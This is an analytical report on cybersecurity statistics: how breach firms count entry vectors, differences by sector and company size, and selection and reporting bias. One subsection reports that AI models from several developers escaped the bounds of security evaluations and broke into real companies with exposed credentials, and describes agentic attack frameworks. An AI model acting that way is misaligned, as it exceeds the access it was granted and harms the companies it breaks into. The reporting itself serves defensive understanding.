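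Unit 42 (2026), the incident response team of Palo Alto Networks, handled more than 750 major incidents in 2025. Its clients were large organizations in over 50 countries whose own security staff had asked for help. The shares come from Palo Alto Networks' *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026). Cisco Talos publishes quarterly percentages without giving the number of cases.

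A dash in the table means these sources give no figure. Verizon uses "pretexting" to mean deceiving somebody in a live conversation, often by phone.

| Source | Cases | Clients | Exploited flaws | Credentials | Phishing | Entry unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | about 20,000 breaches | all kinds, through contributors | 31% | 13% | 16%, plus 6% pretexting | probably within the unlisted 34% |
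| Mandiant | probably 412 investigations | most often technology and finance | 32% | 9% | 6% by email, 11% by voice | left out; number — |
| Sophos | 661 cases | mostly under 1,000 employees | 16% | 42% by unknown means, 16% by guessing | 6% | source of the password in 42%; at most 17% more |
| Unit 42 | over 750 incidents | large organizations | 22% | 65%, including phishing | counted under credentials | — |
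| Cisco Talos, January to March 2026 | — | most often healthcare and public administration | 18% | — | 35% | left out; number — |
| Cisco Talos, April to June 2026 | — | most often healthcare | — | — | over 50% | left out; number — |

Verizon seems to have kept breaches with an unknown entry point in the roughly 20,000 it uses, though this is an inference from its figures. Errors make up about 8 percent of its 22,000 breaches and misuse about 3 percent, and removing only those two groups leaves about 20,000.

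### Why the leading vector differs

Exploited flaws are the most common entry method in Verizon's and Mandiant's reports, while credentials lead by a wide margin in Sophos' report. Exploited flaws account for 16 percent of Sophos' 661 cases and 32 percent of Mandiant's. The margins of error are about 3 and 5 points, so chance can't explain the gap.

Much of the gap comes from cases like Harrow's, in which the intruder had a working password and nobody knows where it came from. Sophos puts them in a general category called "compromised credentials", which holds 42 percent of all its cases. If Sophos dropped these cases as unexplained, exploited flaws would make up

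$$\frac{16.0}{100 - 42.1} \approx 0.28,$$

or 28 percent of the rest. They would lead narrowly over guessed passwords, at 27 percent, and come close to Verizon's and Mandiant's figures. But dropping the cases would throw away something the investigators did establish, which is that the intruder logged in.

Mandiant's category for stolen credentials also typically includes cases whose first trace is a login with a valid password, yet it accounts for only 9 percent, so the treatment of unknowns can't be the whole explanation. Small companies may lose more passwords, keep fewer logs, or both. Sophos found that multi-factor sign-in was missing or incompletely configured in 59 percent of its cases, and without it a stolen password is often enough to get in.

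The ranking also depends on how many vectors a firm groups into one category. Palo Alto Networks reports 65 percent for "identity-based techniques", a category that combines social engineering and misused credentials. In Verizon's data, phishing, pretexting and credential abuse add up to 35 percent, so grouping them the same way would also put them ahead of exploited flaws.

Categories also change from year to year. Credential abuse fell from 22 to 13 percent of the breaches Verizon analyzed in a single year, but Verizon had just added pretexting as a separate vector. Without that addition, the figure would have been 16 percent, so a third of the drop came from the new category.

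Mandiant puts 10 percent of cases in a category for intruders who took over access that somebody else had already gained. One criminal group may break in and pass the access to another, sometimes within 30 seconds. If the first group used a phishing email, another firm might count the case as phishing.

Sophos' figures are for root causes, which it distinguishes from initial access. At Harrow, the initial access was a login through the remote-access server, and the root cause was the stolen password. Two firms could therefore give different but correct accounts of the same intrusion if one reported the point of entry and the other reported the cause.

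Firms also see different kinds of incident. SecurityWeek reports that exploited flaws started 6 percent of the cloud intrusions Mandiant investigated, while voice phishing started 23 percent. The mix can change when a firm changes the services it sells. Sophos saw four times as many attempts to take over business email accounts as the year before, and suspects this is because customers can now hire its investigators by the hour. A small mailbox case counts as much in the percentages as the takeover of a whole domain.

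The share of breaches that started with credential abuse also varied by location, from 5 to 25 percent across the four world regions in Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026).

A single attack campaign can sharply change how intruders get in from one quarter to the next. Cisco Talos (2025) reported that exploitation of internet-facing applications appeared in fewer than 10 percent of its cases from April to June 2025 and in over 60 percent the next quarter. It attributed the jump largely to ToolShell, an attack on Microsoft's SharePoint document servers through flaws that became public that July. The share was nearly 40 percent in the last quarter of 2025. It fell to 18 percent in the first quarter of 2026, when phishing led with 35 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Phishing reclaims the top initial access spot, attackers experiment with AI tools* (2026).

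The number of phishing cases may not have grown between those quarters. For example, a firm might have 100 cases during the campaign, of which 62 involve an exploited application and 16 involve phishing. If the exploited-application cases fell to 8 in a later quarter and everything else stayed the same, the 16 phishing cases would make up 35 percent of the new total of 46. Since Talos publishes no counts, readers can't tell whether phishing rose or other cases fell.

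### Weaknesses used and weaknesses present

The share of breaches that began with each weakness depends on what attackers look for as well as on what companies have. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 companies have an employee with a guessable password and 50 run a vulnerable document server. Attackers scan the internet for the servers and break into 40. They try passwords at only 100 companies and get into 20. Investigators see 60 break-ins, two thirds of them through document servers, although twelve times as many companies have a guessable password.

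The ToolShell figures fit this pattern. Before July 2025, hardly any of Talos' cases involved exploited applications, although the flaws were already in companies' SharePoint servers. A survey of weaknesses in June would have found about as many vulnerable servers as one in early July, but investigators had not yet seen the attack.

"Exploited flaw" can also mean different kinds of weakness. The flaws Mandiant saw most often were in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, and attackers had started using them before a fix existed, so even a company with perfect patching could have been among the first victims. Sophos identified the exact flaw in 52 cases, and about two thirds of those involved a single flaw in SonicWall firewalls. In the median case, the attack came 322 days after the maker had published a fix or a warning, and some of the flaws dated back as far as 2008. Sophos'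 exploited flaws are therefore mostly evidence of late patching, unlike Mandiant's most common ones.

Verizon also studied 991 flaws from CISA's catalog that had drawn some attack activity in the past year. Attackers tried to exploit nearly half of them almost every day, and 80 percent of those dated from before 2024. Attackers presumably keep trying because old flaws still work somewhere, but the number of attempts doesn't show how often they succeed.

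Initial access shares leave out most of the weaknesses an intruder finds inside a network. Harrow's backup account had a guessable password and excessive rights, which determined how much damage the intruder could do, but none of the five sets of shares would include it. In Verizon's data, credential abuse was the first step in 13 percent of breaches but occurred at some point in 39 percent.

Cisco Talos describes an intrusion by the Sinobi ransomware group that resembles the one at Harrow. The intruders went unnoticed for about three days and moved through the network using a service account with an easily cracked password. They then encrypted machines across the domain through the directory's system for distributing settings. A table of initial access methods would leave out these later steps.

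Sophos reports that intruders in its clients' networks tried to reach an Active Directory server a median of 3.4 hours after getting in. Of the Windows servers whose version the investigators could identify, 13 percent were end-of-life and another 27 percent were about to be. The number of end-of-life systems involved in attacks tripled in a year. These figures show that breached networks contain old servers, but not whether old servers are more common there than elsewhere, because Sophos has no comparable group of companies that weren't breached.

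Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 found that preventable gaps, such as excessive trust in accounts or poor visibility, contributed to more than 90 percent of breaches. Weaknesses in accounts and permissions played a material part in almost 90 percent of its investigations. If nine in ten ordinary companies have the same gaps, these figures do little to explain why the breached companies became victims.

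### Intrusions by AI agents

Few of these cases involved an AI system acting as the intruder. Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", although it saw attackers use AI for early steps such as personalized deception. Sophos' responders could verify only one use of generative AI by an attacker that year, a fake video that the target reported and that led to no investigation. Sophos adds that it is nearly impossible to prove that AI helped write a phishing email, so one verified case is a minimum.

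In Verizon's report, the median attacker who used AI as an assistant sought its help with 15 known techniques. Fewer than 2.5 percent of observations of AI-assisted malware involved techniques that are rare in known malware. Some of the report's results come from Anthropic's records of misuse, which *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes as the result of a year of investigating attackers. An AI company sees only the attackers who use its own models, and those it catches may be the less careful ones.

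According to TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), researchers also documented the first state-sponsored attack that an AI system executed. This is a single case, and Verizon's and Sophos' data end in October 2025, so their reports can't show how common such attacks became in 2026.

More recently, Martin (2026) reported for the news site The Record, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had gone beyond the boundaries of security evaluations over the summer and reached real systems. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Google said its Gemini model breached three companies during one test, but Martin gives no total for the four developers.

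These incidents are useful evidence because nobody planted the weaknesses for the models to find. They show that current models can get into at least some real systems without relying on an unusual flaw. They don't give a success rate, which would also require knowing how many systems the models failed to enter. Entering three companies would be alarming if the models had tried only four, but if they had tried several thousand, nearly all would have kept the models out. The developers would also have to say how long the models searched and what help they had at the start.

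In September, Martin wrote that cyberattacks had not yet risen on a scale comparable to the record rate of software fixes. Two months later, Britain's NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a warning about AI agents in attacks. Martin (2026) reported on November 24, in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organizations in several sectors had reported incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs originally built for red teams that let an AI model run attack tools by itself.

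The agency stated that none of the exploited weaknesses were "new or novel", and that the tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker lacks. The tools do let an attacker get more work done. They search exhaustively, work faster than people and cost little to run, partly because attackers can use cheap open models. The agency's examples are a forgotten key or an unprotected interface between programs, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an agent can find in minutes. The access key in Harrow's old upload script is a weakness of this kind.

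An incident handler co-wrote the NCSC's post, but it gives no number of cases, so a "marked rise" could mean from five incidents to twenty or from fifty to five hundred. The best-known example is an intrusion at the European Commission in October, in which the intruders reportedly used a framework called Artex. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex.

Like the agency's cases, the evaluation incidents involved familiar weaknesses, but both sets of cases overrepresent simple attacks. An agent that tries everything will usually find an easy opening before a hard one, and the NCSC says current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect. Investigators are less likely to recognize an agent that works quietly, or to tell it apart from a person with a stolen password. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be stealthier, in which case more of their intrusions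 could go unexplained.

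## Comparisons between sectors and organization sizes

Sophos' clients are mostly small companies and Unit 42's are large ones, which may be part of why the two firms report such different break-ins. Researchers have to measure many organizations in the same way to learn how much the organizations themselves differ. In the studies that do this, two companies in one industry can differ far more than two industries do, so a description of the typical enterprise is a poor guide to any particular network.

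### Patching and malware in 28,000 enterprises

*Mind Your Own Business* (Kotzias, Bilge and colleagues, 2019) followed about 28,000 enterprises in 67 industries from April 2015 to December 2017. All were Symantec customers that had agreed to share data. Symantec's security products recorded which files appeared on 82 million Windows computers, which showed when a program such as Firefox was updated. Data on the enterprises' 73 million internet-facing servers came from Censys scans.

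The enterprises averaged about 2,900 computers each, more than ten times the number of devices in Harrow. The 1,100 banks averaged about 15,000 and the 1,400 machinery makers about 1,100, while some enterprises had only one computer.

Over the nearly three years of the study, 16 percent of bank computers encountered malware or unwanted software such as adware, the lowest share of any industry. The highest was 76 percent, at makers of electrical equipment. An encounter means only that a suspicious file appeared, so these shares depend on the rule for counting a file as suspicious. Across all industries, the share was 41 percent under the researchers' loose rule and 13 percent under their strict one.

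Industries differed much less in how fast they patched. Across 12 common desktop programs, the top-ranked industry, communications equipment, took 53 days on average to patch half of its vulnerable computers and 152 days to patch 90 percent. Department stores and similar retailers ranked last, with 61 and 193 days.

Individual enterprises differed much more than industry averages did. Among those with at least 1,000 computers, the ten fastest patched 90 percent of their machines in under 10 days, while the ten slowest took 500 days on average. This contrast is partly expected, because extremes always differ more than averages. Still, the fastest enterprise came from hotels, restaurants and leisure, which was near the bottom of the industry ranking, and the slowest came from capital markets, which ranked fifth. Cyberwatching.eu's *Why are systems (still) not updated after all these attacks*,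 a set of slides on the study, warns that risk estimates based only on a company's sector are seriously flawed.

An industry's patching rank also differed between servers and desktops. Companies that supply several utilities, such as gas and electricity, ranked first for patching servers and 58th for patching desktop programs. Department stores ranked eighth for servers and last for desktops.

Old systems turned up in every industry. In 2017, three years after Microsoft ended support for Windows XP, 43 percent of the enterprises studied still had at least one computer running it, including more than 500 of the banks. The enterprises had 466,000 XP computers, only about 0.6 percent of all the computers studied. Half of the enterprises with XP encountered ransomware, compared with 31 percent of all enterprises. This doesn't prove that XP caused the difference, because a larger company is more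 likely both to have an old computer somewhere and to encounter ransomware.

The researchers had no data on companies without security products, which they expected to be in worse condition. They also could not see servers inside the networks, such as Harrow's backup server, or anything about permissions and passwords. Their patching times for desktop programs leave out computers that never got the fix, which is like calculating Birch's median without its 18 neglected machines.

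They compared the malware found on companies' computers with blacklists of the kind Liu and colleagues used to predict breaches. Shipping and construction materials were among the ten industries with the most malware, but also among the ten with the fewest blacklisted addresses.

*Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) assessed 129 organizations operating in France from outside, without trying to log in or exploit anything. It rated 46 percent of them at high or critical risk, and 60 percent lacked protection against emails forged in their name. In March 2026, the researchers sent private reports covering 40 of the organizations. Eight months later, about half of the critical and high findings were gone, and the rate was the same for organizations that had not received a report. The study covered no other sector, so it can't show whether shipping is worse than average.

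### What "typical" hides in penetration tests

Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) compares how quickly organizations fix what testers find, using more than 16,500 tests that the security firm Cobalt ran at nearly 3,000 organizations over five years. It measures the half-life of high-risk findings, which is the time it takes to fix half of all such findings, including those still open. The best organizations had a half-life of 10 days, and the slowest tenth had a half-life of 249 days. Both groups started with about the same share of high-risk findings.

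The typical organization in these data fixed 86 percent of its high-risk findings, but all the organizations together fixed only about half. Wade Baker, a co-founder of Cyentia, explains in Cobalt's *The State of Pentesting Report* that both can be true because organizations with many findings tend to fix a smaller share. Suppose seven companies have 10 findings each and fix 9, while three companies have 60 each and fix 20. The median company has fixed 90 percent, but the ten together have fixed 123 of 250, or 49 percent. An intruder who chose one of these companies at random would usually find one that had fixed most of its findings, but 120 of the 127 open findings are at the three companies that started with 60.

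Part of the gap may exist because the lower figure, which Cyentia's own summary gives as 52 percent, covers findings of every severity, and companies have less reason to hurry to fix minor ones.

### Large firms have more controls and fix things more slowly

Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) covers more than 16,000 tests at over 2,700 organizations across ten years. Organizations with more than 5,000 employees took a median of 61 days to fix serious findings, compared with 27 days for those with 100 or fewer.

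That evidence makes small firms look safer, but *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), suggests the opposite. Interviewers questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, in a sample meant to represent businesses of all sizes. *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025), a technical report on the previous round, notes that surveys without the smallest businesses miss the overwhelming majority of businesses. In the table, medium businesses, like Harrow, have 50 to 249 employees, and large ones have 250 or more.

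| | All businesses | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor sign-in for a network or application | 47% | 79% | 90% |
| Policy to install security updates within 14 days | 34% | 56% | 73% |
| Security monitoring tools or any monitoring of users | 48% | 80% | 91% |
| List of critical assets | 29% | 59% | 70% |
| Identified a breach or attack in the past year | 43% | 65% | 69% |

Larger businesses reported more attacks despite having more controls. Most of these attacks were phishing emails, and a company with more staff receives more of them and probably has someone who records them.

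The two sets of results are compatible because DSIT records whether a business has a control, while Cyentia records how long a repair takes. A firm of 20 people with 25 devices might be missing a patch on 12 percent of them, or 3 devices. A company with 8,000 devices and much better controls might be missing it on 2 percent, or 160 devices. The larger company's share of unpatched devices is one sixth of the smaller firm's, but it has over fifty times as many of them.

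A large organization also needs more people to agree before it can fix anything. Dissanayake (2022), in *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management*, studied an Australian state health agency that had hired an American multinational to patch the operating systems of its 1,500 servers. Other teams at the agency handled the patches that had nothing to do with security, and the study alone involved eight teams. Suppose one server runs five programs with different owners, and each owner accepts downtime on a given weekend 80 percent of the time. All five agree on only

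$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33,$$

or 33 percent, of weekends, so the patch waits about three weekends on average. At a firm with one administrator, it can go on the same evening.

Cobalt's *State of Pentesting 2025* similarly speculates that smaller clients tend to have newer and simpler systems, while large ones have to work around legacy systems, formal change procedures and several departments. This is plausible, but the small firms in the data are unusual. Only 13 percent of British businesses had a penetration test in the past year, according to DSIT, so a firm of 60 people that pays for one is probably more careful than most firms its size. Many of Cobalt's tests are also of web and mobile applications, which a developer may be able to fix in an afternoon. The 27-day figure therefore can't be applied to an old server in a small company's office.

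DSIT's percentages have a different problem, which is that organizations with a policy to patch within 14 days may not follow it. In the survey that accompanies Cyentia's 2026 edition, 57 percent of senior executives said that their organization consistently met its deadlines for fixing findings, but only 15 percent of the staff who do the work agreed. In the smallest British businesses, the owner or chief executive often answered DSIT's questions.

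### Five sectors

Cobalt's half-lives by sector are unstable. Its *State of Pentesting in the Healthcare Industry*, which uses the 2026 data, gives 38 days for software companies, 55 for both health care and finance, 69 for education, 73 for manufacturing and 96 for utilities. A year earlier, Cobalt had put health care at 244 days. Hospitals are unlikely to have become four times as fast at fixing findings in a year. The 2025 edition pooled ten years of tests and the 2026 edition five, so old findings that nobody fixed may have dropped out.

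**Health care** organizations fix the easier findings quickly. The findings they fixed took 37 days on average, but the half-life of 55 days also reflects those they left open, some of which are presumably on certified medical devices. The label "health care" covers different kinds of organizations. In the Symantec data, 34 percent of computers at health care providers encountered malware or unwanted software, compared with 71 percent at makers of medical equipment.

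**Manufacturers** keep using machines after their software is out of date. One large manufacturer told DSIT's interviewers that "our machines rely on old software" and would therefore fail Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic security. Manufacturing's half-life of 73 days in Cobalt's data is nearly twice that of software companies, although Cobalt's tests probably include few production machines.

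Cobalt's *Financial Services Industry Strong at Prevention but Weak at Vulnerability Remediation* reports that finance has one of the lowest rates of serious findings but takes a median of 61 days to fix them, ranking 11th of 13 industries for speed. The 500 banks with Windows XP fit this pattern, since a bank can have strong defenses and still be unable to switch off an old system.

Schools have more controls on paper than businesses do. In the education part of its survey, DSIT found a 14-day patching policy at 45 percent of primary schools and 62 percent of secondary schools, against 34 percent of businesses, with margins of error of about six percentage points. Schools compare well partly because most businesses are very small. Among medium businesses, the figure is 56 percent. But schools often lack time. A respondent at one primary school said they did not ask suppliers for "anything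 except a pleasant telephone manner". Sophos' *State of Ransomware in Education Report 2026* (2026) found that 42 percent of school-level ransomware victims blamed security gaps they had not known about.

Nearly all universities have monitoring tools, but only 20 percent allow access solely from devices they own, compared with 66 percent of businesses. The university network on which Lin and colleagues tested AI agents was therefore probably more open to unfamiliar laptops than a company's would be.

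Local government is missing from these comparisons. DSIT samples businesses, charities and educational institutions but not councils, and Cobalt's 2026 ranking has no government category. The evidence on local government is mostly single cases, such as the Belgian city whose domain Maes took over, which are not enough to calculate a rate.

### AI models and the code of nine public bodies

Central government has tried using AI to find its own weaknesses. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly hackathons at nine British government organizations. The center ran them because a model that scores well on a benchmark can't necessarily find and fix real vulnerabilities. The teams produced 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each, not counting staff time.

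The models read source code that the organizations had already published, and did not attack live networks. Each team built its own method. One passed every code repository through six AI agents in turn, each checking the previous agent's work. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding because a backup mechanism was in place. Another team first ran ordinary scanning programs, then had models investigate the results and combine separate findings into attack paths.

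The most serious findings would have let intruders bypass a login, see private data or run their own code. One was in an old automated process attached to the code of a major digital service. The process would run instructions that any outsider put in a comment. The organizations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anybody had exploited them. Some of the 407 findings were already known, and other safeguards covered them.

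The trial is good evidence that real weaknesses of this kind exist in code that had passed review before publication, and that models can find them cheaply. It does not show how weak government networks are. The center does not give the number of repositories or lines of code searched, so the rate of weaknesses cannot be calculated, and the legacy systems that Britain's National Audit Office counted would appear in the findings only if their code was public. As in AISI's review of its own platform, people had to check the models' reports, and the center found that agents produced candidate weaknesses far faster than staff could validate them. A second phase will extend the search to unpublished code.

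### Which organizations resemble a small range

AISI describes the systems its range results bear on as "small, weakly defended". The five ranges or range families with published inventories have between 5 and about 54 ordinary hosts, which suggests a firm with a few dozen staff, but their layout suggests a larger firm. Balassone and colleagues' scenario has seven segments and a load balancer for 20 hosts, whereas a real firm of that size might have a single office network and keep its email in the cloud. The smallest businesses may have no domain for an intruder to take over.

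Ranges without defenders more closely resemble businesses that nobody monitors. In DSIT's survey, 52 percent of all businesses and 20 percent of medium ones had neither security monitoring tools nor any monitoring of users. The share without effective monitoring is probably higher, because some businesses that have the tools may not read the alerts. However, 64 percent of small businesses and 70 percent of medium ones pay an outside firm for security, and some of those firms monitor around the clock.

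The closest match to a cyber range is therefore an established company with perhaps 20 to 100 employees that still runs its own Windows domain, has one or two administrators and has nobody checking alerts. Small manufacturers, such as Harrow before it bought its competitor, are good candidates. Banks are poor candidates because they have thousands of computers and strong monitoring, and universities are poor candidates because they have many unmanaged devices. Even the closest match resembles a range only in size and defenses, because a small company may have no path to domain administrator.

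## How selection and reporting distort the statistics

Nearly all published statistics on weak networks come from firms that sell penetration tests, vulnerability scanners or investigations, and are based on those firms' customers. If Harrow Fittings had never bought any of these services, it would be missing from those statistics. Censys's internet scans would still have detected its remote-access server, and a government phone survey might have reached the company.

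Selection bias occurs when the networks measured differ systematically from the networks readers apply the statistic to. Reporting bias comes later, when a publisher decides which results to release and how to word them.

### How far a biased sample can mislead

Suppose testers take over 60 percent of the networks they test, and that 10 percent of all networks get a test. The tested networks that fall are then 6 percent of all networks. Nobody knows what would happen to the other 90 percent. If $q$ is the share of untested networks that would fall,

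$$\text{general rate} = 0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9\,q,$$

which is 6 percent if none of them would fall and 96 percent if all of them would.

The economist Charles Manski developed this kind of reasoning, called partial identification. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends it for databases of AI incidents, where the range widens as the share of unreported incidents grows. For networks, the range is as wide as the untested share. Running more attacks on the same customers doesn't narrow it, so results from Picus Security's 136 million simulated attacks can't be generalized to other companies without a further assumption. Britain's DSIT found that 13 percent of businesses had a penetration test in the past year, which would make the range 8 to 95 percent.

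Assumptions about the untested networks narrow the range:

| Assumption | General takeover rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6% to 96% |
| Untested networks are at least as weak as tested ones | 60% to 96% |
| Untested networks are no weaker than tested ones | 6% to 60% |
| Between 30% and 70% of untested networks would fall | 33% to 69% |
| Untested networks are just like tested ones | 60% |
| None, but a law gets 90% of networks tested and 60% of those fall | 54% to 64% |

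The assumption that untested firms are just like tested ones is more believable when researchers compare similar firms, for example only manufacturers with 100 to 250 employees. But this matches firms only on recorded traits, which may not include why they bought a test. Two neighboring factories of the same size may both buy tests, one because its insurer insists and the other because an intruder nearly got in last year.

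Random sampling avoids selection bias if every owner agrees to a test. If testers compromised 60 of 100 networks chosen this way, the margin of error would be about 10 points. If 30 owners refused and testers compromised 42 of the other 70 networks, the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 42 to 72 percent.

### Who gets into each sample

The table gives the likely direction of the error when somebody applies each kind of figure to organizations in general.

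| Evidence | How an organization gets into the data | Probable effect on the picture of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration tests | buys a test, or asks CISA for one | unknown |
| Automated attack simulations | buys a simulation product | understates |
| Free audit tools | an administrator downloads the tool and answers a survey | unknown |
| SpecterOps' directory graphs | becomes a client | overstates for small companies, unknown for large ones |
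| Inventories and patch records | buys a tool and points it at its machines | understates |
| Internet scans | has a machine on the public internet | unknown for internal networks |
| Cloud scans | connects its accounts to a vendor's product | unknown |
| Breach investigations | suffers a break-in, notices it and calls for help or reports it | overstates |
| DSIT's survey | answers when an interviewer calls | understates |

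The direction of the bias in penetration test statistics is unknown because companies buy the tests for opposite reasons. A careful company tests every year and fixes what the testers find, while another calls a tester for the first time after a scare. The mix of clients varies by testing firm, and nobody publishes it. The users of Semperis' free audit tool are a similar mixture. Among the penetration test results, Positive Technologies' rate of 100 percent is an exception in that it can't be too low.

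Inventories and patch records probably understate how weak enterprise networks are, because companies that pay for a scanner tend to patch more carefully than others and to leave forgotten machines out of their records. Scanner errors can exaggerate the weakness, but probably not by enough to outweigh these effects.

Breach investigations overstate how weak typical networks are, because the networks that intruders got into are presumably weaker than average. In an appendix to Verizon's 2026 report, the risk consultant Tony Martin-Vegue notes that the victims still range from easy targets to well-defended organizations that met a determined attacker. Martin-Vegue also warns against the common mistake of reading the share of the report's breaches that involved ransomware, 48 percent, as an organization's chance of a ransomware attack. An attack gets into the data only if it succeeds, somebody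 notices it, the record is detailed enough and the case reaches one of Verizon's contributors.

DSIT surveys a random sample of businesses, so its main weakness is that owners may be wrong about their own controls. Many surveys of small businesses don't sample at random. *The Good, The Bad and The Missing* (2021), a review of research on small Australian businesses, reports consistently low response rates, which can lead researchers to survey whichever firms are easy to reach.

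### When a weakness in breached networks means nothing

Investigators often report that a certain share of breached networks had a given weakness. That alone is no evidence that the weakness raises the risk of a breach. Say intruders breach 20 of 1,000 networks, and investigators find the weakness in 30 percent of the 20, or 6 networks. What follows depends on how many of the 1,000 networks have it:

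| Share of all networks with the weakness | Breach rate with it | Breach rate without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.0% | 1.6% | 3.9 |
| 30% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 60% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.3 |

If 30 percent of breached networks have a weakness and 30 percent of all networks have it too, the weakness is not associated with added risk. If 60 percent of all networks have it, it looks protective, probably because the networks that have it differ in some other way.

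Sophos found multi-factor sign-in missing or incomplete in 59 percent of its cases but gives no comparison group. DSIT's survey provides a rough one. It found that 53 percent of all British businesses, but only 21 percent of medium ones, did not report using two-factor sign-in for a network or application. A business without two-factor sign-in would be 1.3 times as likely as others to appear among Sophos' cases based on the 53 percent figure, and 5.4 times as likely based on the 21 percent figure. Both ratios are probably too high, because Sophos also counts incomplete setups, which DSIT's question would miss.

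Even a proper comparison group can mislead. In the data of Kotzias and colleagues, half of the enterprises with a Windows XP computer encountered ransomware, and their other figures imply a rate of about 17 percent for the rest, so the ratio is 3. To judge whether some hidden cause could explain such a ratio, *Quantifying Automation Risk* describes the E-value. For a ratio $R$ it is

$$R + \sqrt{R(R-1)} = 3 + \sqrt{6} \approx 5.4.$$

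To account for the whole difference, a hidden cause such as company size would have to make both having an XP computer and encountering ransomware at least 5.4 times as likely. Size could easily have that effect on XP. If XP machines were spread at random, a firm with 20 computers would have an 11 percent chance of having at least one, and a firm with 500 would have a 95 percent chance.

*SoK* (Woods and Böhme, 2021), a review of studies that measure harm from cyberattacks, proposes a way to deal with such hidden causes. It treats a company's security, which nobody can observe directly, as an underlying factor that shows up in several measurable signs. It also shows that simple correlations give spurious results. In DSIT's survey, for example, large businesses have more controls than small ones and report more attacks, but that doesn't mean the controls attract attackers.

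### Headlines, trends and categories

Every one of the more than 16,000 penetration tests in Cyentia Institute's 2025 data found at least one reportable issue, but only 13 percent of all the findings were serious. Like Picus' figure for cracked passwords, figures for "at least one" problem rise when the publisher looks harder.

Many apparent trends come from changes in who is in the data. Verizon's contributors come and go, and for its 2026 report it expanded its bulk collection of data on extortion campaigns and ransomware groups. The number of breaches behind its figures on entry points doubled to about 20,000. Ransomware's share of all breaches rose from 44 to 48 percent, which may be a real increase, but better collection alone could produce the same rise. If 44 of 100 breaches involve ransomware and better collection adds 8 more ransomware cases, the share becomes 52 of 108, or 48 percent.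 Verizon warns that its data may overrepresent ransomware because examples are so plentiful. Its stated margin of error for breaches, at least 0.9 percentage points, covers only random variation.

Sophos' mix of clients has changed too. Manufacturers' share of its cases fell from 25 percent in 2023 to 16 percent in 2024, according to Sophos' previous report, and rose to 20 percent in 2025. A weakness typical of factories would therefore have seemed to become less common and then more common, even if the proportion of factories with it had stayed the same.

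The time intruders go unnoticed also depends on the mix of cases. Among Sophos' 2025 cases, the median was 2 days at customers it already monitored and 5 days at those that called it in. If these were averages, raising the monitored share from 40 to 69 percent would cut the overall figure from 3.8 days to 2.9, even if neither group caught intruders any sooner. Some of the recent improvement is real, though, since the median for the call-in cases alone fell 29 percent in a year.

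Disclosure laws can also distort breach statistics. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) notes that recorded data breaches in the United States grew substantially after states began requiring companies to disclose them.

Vendors also define their categories around what they sell. Sophos counts 67 percent of its cases as "identity-related", a category that combines guessed passwords, phishing, stolen login tokens, overtrusted partners and every case where an intruder had a working password from an unknown source. Sophos, which sells protection, also reports unprotected systems in 29 percent of cases. Semperis scores directories against its own list of checks, and SpecterOps counts attack paths with its own program. The weaknesses they count are real, but a company that sold backup software would have produced a different list from the same networks.

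Many figures also lack a usable denominator. According to Help Net Security, Mandiant calculates the share for each entry method using only the investigations where it could identify one. In its data for 2024, the entry point was unknown in 34 percent of cases, and exploited flaws made up 34 percent of the rest (figures collected in Ali and Hicks (2026), *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*). Exploited flaws therefore accounted for at least 22 percent of all cases, and for as much as 56 percent if they were also behind every unexplained case. For stolen credentials the range is 11 to 45 percent. These ranges overlap, so Mandiant's data don't show which was more common.

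These distortions are harder to check when methods are unpublished, as with the sample behind SpecterOps' figure for users with an attack path. Academic studies can leave out such details too. *Unaware, Unfunded and Uneducated* (2023), a review of research on security in small and medium-sized businesses, covered 102 studies that used interviews or surveys and found that they often did not explain how they had chosen the businesses. Medical journals have had a reporting standard for trials since 1995, but the review found no equivalent in cybersecurity.

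### What researchers have made of security statistics

The harshest assessment, and one of the oldest, is *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011), which concluded that surveys of cybercrime losses were so biased that "no faith whatever can be placed in their findings". The title refers to sex surveys in which men report three to nine times as many opposite-sex partners as women do, although the two averages must be about equal. Most of that gap comes from a few men who claim very high numbers.

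Losses from crime are just as skewed. When 1,000 respondents represent 200 million people, one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate. The US Federal Trade Commission's estimate of losses from identity theft fell from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006, then jumped to $54 billion in 2008. The commission had discarded two answers from the 2006 survey that would have added $37.3 billion and made the three estimates roughly equal.

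Counts of weaknesses can be similarly lopsided, so the average number of flaws per company can depend heavily on whether the sample includes a few neglected companies. Florêncio and Herley advise readers to ignore any survey that doesn't disclose its method, and any average reported without the median or another measure of how concentrated the results are.

They also calculated what happens when victims are more willing to respond than other people. If half of the victims and a tenth of everyone else respond, victims are five times as likely to be in the sample, and a true rate of 2 percent appears as 9 percent. The same formula gives a proportionally smaller distortion for common problems, because a rate can't exceed 100 percent. If companies with weak networks were five times as likely as others to hire a tester, a takeover rate of 83 percent among clients would correspond to 50 percent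 among all companies. This error is serious, but it would not make a rare weakness appear almost universal.

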